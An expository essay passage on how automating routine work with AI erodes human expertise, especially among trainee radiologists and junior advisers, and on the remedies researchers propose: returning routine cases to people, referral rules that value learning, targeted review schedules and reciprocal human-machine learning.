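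The cases left to people are also the wrong ones for learning. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that people who step in only for difficult cases and failures lack the awareness that routine work would have given them. A radiologist spots a suspicious shadow on a chest X-ray by comparing it with normal ones, and learns what normal looks like by reading many of them. If a program reports the normal images, experienced radiologists can still draw on their memories of them, but trainees never form those memories.

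In many occupations, juniors build expertise by repeating narrow tasks, and organisations are likely to automate those tasks first. Tomašev and colleagues call this a threat to the apprenticeship pipeline. *Towards Hybrid Intelligence in Learning Organizations* (Tan, Aartsen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Legal Desk, a Dutch service where advisers answer people's questions about employment, family and tenancy law. New advisers learn mostly on the job and need at least a year and a half to become experienced. Much of what they learn comes from hallway conversations and chat messages, and nobody documents it systematically.

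One client wanted to stay in the Netherlands after separating from her Dutch partner, and was considering whether to report the break-up to the immigration authorities. The adviser suggested that she concentrate on finding a job, because her permit was still valid and employment could extend her stay. If software answered all the straightforward questions, new advisers would have to start with cases like this one, in which the problem to solve is different from the one the client asks about.

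An employer may have little reason to prevent this loss, since a junior it trains can leave for a competitor. In *From Automation to Augmentation*, Espinal Maya (2026) argues that firms therefore invest too little in workplaces that develop people's abilities. His model has two stable outcomes, one of which he calls an "automation trap". There is little evidence on how to avoid this trap. Only four of the 120 papers he reviewed dealt with how to divide tasks between people and AI.

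### Whether supervising is a skill of its own

People who stop doing a task may get better at supervising it. Heydari (2026), in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, treats a person's ability as several separate skills, including doing the work, overseeing it and framing the problem. Delegating work can weaken a person's ability to do it while improving their ability to oversee it. If so, Huang and Vishnoi's single number for skill can't show both changes, and an organisation could reasonably let people forget how to do work that they have learned to check.

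People probably learn most from supervising a machine when they can see whether its work succeeded. A programmer who no longer writes much code can still run the machine's code, read the error messages and learn which requests produce reliable results. Someone supervising a good X-ray program has much less to learn from, because the program seldom makes a mistake. Planting errors would give reviewers more practice, as long as the hospital tells them afterwards what they missed. Skill at supervising the program also doesn't help much when it breaks down and somebody has to read the images without it.

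Heydari distinguishes lost skill from reduced effort, which the Polish colonoscopy study could not do. As a machine improves, checking its work catches fewer errors, so people may check less even though they still have the skill. An organisation can find out which has happened by giving people a strong reason to check a standard set of cases carefully. If they catch the errors, they have kept the skill.

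### Learning from each other

Some researchers have tried to design systems in which both people and machines learn. *Reciprocal Human-Machine Learning* (2023), by Dov Te'eni and colleagues, describes a cycle in which experts and a model work on the same classification task, exchange feedback and learn from it. The idea comes partly from studies of how people learn in pairs. *Reciprocal Human Machine Learning (RHML)*, an earlier position paper, cites Havruta, the Jewish tradition of studying texts with a partner.

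Te'eni and colleagues built Fusion, a tool for sorting messages from online forums, and developed it through case studies on drug trafficking and hacker attacks. The task suits the approach because there are too many messages for experts to read, while models often miss the context that gives a message its meaning. Two experiments then tracked how both people and models learned over eight cycles. That is long enough to see both change, but too short to show whether an expert keeps a skill for years.

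For the feedback to work, people and machines need a common language. *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of systems in which people and machines decide together, points out that this language has to be simple enough for the machine to process but meaningful enough for a person to use. A radiologist can explain that a shadow is an old scar, but the program can learn from this only if engineers have built a way for the explanation to change the model.

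*Exploring Human and Artificial Intelligence Collaboration and Its Impact on Organizational Performance* (Sturm, 2023) analysed the records of a group of traders who worked alongside a machine-learning system that also traded. The traders and the system learned from each other and together did better than either did alone, which is rare in experiments. However, this is a single exploratory case, and profits and losses soon show who was right in trading, while many other decisions lack such quick feedback.

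Reciprocal learning has two main drawbacks. People have to spend time on cases that the machine could have decided without them, which cancels some of the labour savings from automation. People and the machine may also come to make the same mistakes, so a hospital that tries this should track both how accurate each is and how much their errors overlap.

Te'eni (2025) argues in *Reciprocal Human-AI Collaboration* that performance can no longer be the only basis for dividing tasks between people and machines. Learning to defer still divides tasks by performance alone.

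### Giving routine cases back

A simpler way to preserve skill is to occasionally give people tasks the machine would otherwise have kept. Tomašev and colleagues suggest doing this even though it is less efficient. They also suggest that experts write down their reasons or list what could go wrong, so that they keep thinking. They have not tested either idea.

In the 1,000-case example, suppose the hospital returns 50 of the machine's 700 confident cases to radiologists each day. The radiologists get 92% of such cases right and the machine gets 98%, so letting the radiologists decide would mean three more wrong answers a day. The hospital can avoid this by having them read each image without seeing the machine's answer, then keeping the machine's answer unless further evidence shows that it is wrong. At six minutes an image, the extra reading would still take five hours a day, adding a quarter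 to the time already spent on the 200 referrals.

If the hospital picks the 50 images at random, the readings also serve as an audit of the program. A small audit would not provide enough practice, because seven images a day shared among ten radiologists is less than one each.

Returning even 50 cases a day to radiologists may not be enough. It lowers the machine's share from 80% to 75%. In Huang and Vishnoi's model with a fixed share, that raises long-run skill only from 0.11 to 0.14 if forgetting is strong (Δ = 2), and from 0.71 to 0.77 if it is weak (Δ = 0.1). A hospital therefore needs to measure how quickly its radiologists lose skill before it decides how many cases to return.

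These readings would also show a decline that other figures can hide. In Heydari's example, people's accuracy with AI falls from 90% to 85%, and their accuracy without it falls from 80% to 70%. The AI's benefit appears to have grown from 10 points to 15, although people have become less accurate in both cases.

Another approach is to make delegation less attractive. Huang and Vishnoi add a penalty to each delegated task, which could stand for extra effort or for the value of the lost practice. In the earlier example, the trainee who delegated 30% of tasks ended up with low skill. A penalty of 0.11 per delegated task, equal to the machine's initial advantage over the trainee, would be enough to put the same trainee on the path to full skill. However, a penalty high enough to protect beginners also discourages harmless delegation.

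Practice should also include the kinds of case that the machine tends to get wrong, as long as the hospital has another source for the right answers. Heydari describes two people who are both right 68% of the time without AI but who succeed on different cases. The one who does well where the AI fails is the more valuable partner.

### Matching cases to a junior's skill

Juniors need cases they can learn from, and neither random selection nor a referral queue is designed to provide them. Tomašev and colleagues propose routing software that tracks each junior's progress and assigns tasks just beyond what they can do alone. The AI would at first supply templates or do part of the work, then withdraw this help as the junior improved.

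Some older evidence suggests that choosing examples for each learner helps. In *Becoming the Expert* (2015), a computer taught people to classify images and chose which image to show each person next. People learned better this way than with simpler selection methods. The computer already had the right answers, however. A hospital could provide these by using old images whose outcomes it has since confirmed, which would also avoid any risk to patients.

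Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, propose deciding task by task how a medical trainee should use AI. AI may do work the trainee cannot yet do or check, support a trainee who is still doing the reasoning, or extend the abilities of someone who already has the skill. Some tasks should involve only human teachers, because they need human judgement or because skipping the practice would do too much damage. As trainees learn, a task can move from one category to another.

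This proposal is also untested, and it depends on trainees recognising how much they know. Tsim and colleagues cite a study of 157 first-year medical students working with simulated patients, in which at least 95% overestimated their own performance. Regular tests without AI would be a safer basis for assigning cases than trainees' self-assessments. But the tests take time, and an employer could use the results to decide whom to promote or dismiss.

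A referral system could take training into account with a small change to its rule. Suppose a senior radiologist's expected errors and fee add up to 0.12 for a certain case, and a junior's add up to 0.15. Ordinary learning to defer sends the case to the senior. If the hospital values what the junior would learn at 0.04, the junior's total falls to 0.11 and the case goes to the junior:

*choose the junior when extra cost today < value of what the junior will learn*

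Heydari applies the same reasoning to any choice that changes people's future abilities. The value of learning is hard to estimate, and the patients who risk a worse reading today may never benefit from the junior's later skill. Having a senior check the junior's reading protects these patients, but the hospital then pays for the time of both.

### Directing scarce review

When experts have little time, an organisation can direct their reviews to where the most can be learned. Heydari tested this in a simulation where four cases arrive in each of 30 periods. Every case needs correct outputs from three stages, such as a technical assessment, a resource assessment and a compliance check. An AI produces each output, each stage has its own specialist, and there is time to review only one output per period.

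At the start, each AI is wrong 40% of the time, and a specialist who reviews a wrong output corrects it 40% of the time. Each review gives the specialist a 25% chance of improving, and each successful correction has an 80% chance of improving that stage's AI.

The first reviews produce an immediate net loss. A review corrects an error 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), but the case is completed only if the other two outputs are also right, which happens 36% of the time. Each review therefore completes about 0.06 extra cases on average, less than the roughly 0.08 that Heydari deducts for it. But if the correction raises one AI's accuracy from 60% to 75%, the expected number of completed cases rises from 0.86 to 1.08 in every later period.

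| How the organisation assigns reviews | Completed cases, after costs |
|---|---|
| At random | 26.30 |
| In rotation | 26.60 |
| By the best schedule fixed in advance | 26.62 |
| By the best policy that responds to progress | 29.15 |

The totals give slightly less weight to later cases. The best policy did about 11% better than random assignment, and a simple rule achieved almost all of that gain. Under this rule, the organisation reviews the stage with the least accurate AI, breaks ties in favour of the more capable specialist, and generally stops reviewing once no AI can improve further.

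The benefit came mostly from the machines' learning. Responding to progress added 2.53 cases over the best fixed schedule when both people and AIs could learn, 1.04 when only the AIs could, and almost nothing when only people could. A hospital whose program stops learning after approval could therefore expect little benefit from this rule.

Nobody in the simulation forgets anything, either. Once the AIs are as good as they can get, the rule stops giving the specialists practice, and Huang and Vishnoi would expect the specialists' skill to start fading then. The rule also breaks ties in favour of the more capable specialist, which delays practice for those who need it most. An organisation that wants to keep its people skilled would have to guarantee each of them a minimum amount of practice.

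### How much to explore and how often to adjust

*Coordinating Human and Machine Learning for Effective Organizational Learning* (Sturm, Gerlach and colleagues, 2021) simulates organisations in which people and machine-learning systems both contribute to a common stock of knowledge. Simulations of this kind go back to a 1991 model by James March, in which people learn from what their organisation knows and the organisation learns from its best-informed members. If everyone adopts the organisation's beliefs too quickly, they end up thinking alike and have nothing new to contribute. Somebody has to keep exploring, which means looking for ideas the organisation doesn't already have.

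Sturm and colleagues found that machine learning can reduce how much of this exploring people need to do. They also found that people's adjustments to the systems mostly help, but can help less or even do harm under some conditions, so reconfiguring a model more often is not always better. One plausible reason is that people can pass on their own mistakes along with their corrections.

In fast-changing environments, relying on knowledge from machines can help an organisation learn, but only if it invests heavily in setting up the systems and coordinates them well with people. An organisation that buys a system mainly to save money may not make that investment.

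Exploration is different from routine practice, so these results do not mean people can safely stop doing the work. A hospital might let a program search millions of old X-rays for new warning signs while its radiologists keep reading routine chest X-rays. When the program finds a pattern, someone still has to judge whether it is a sign of disease or a mark left by a particular scanner.
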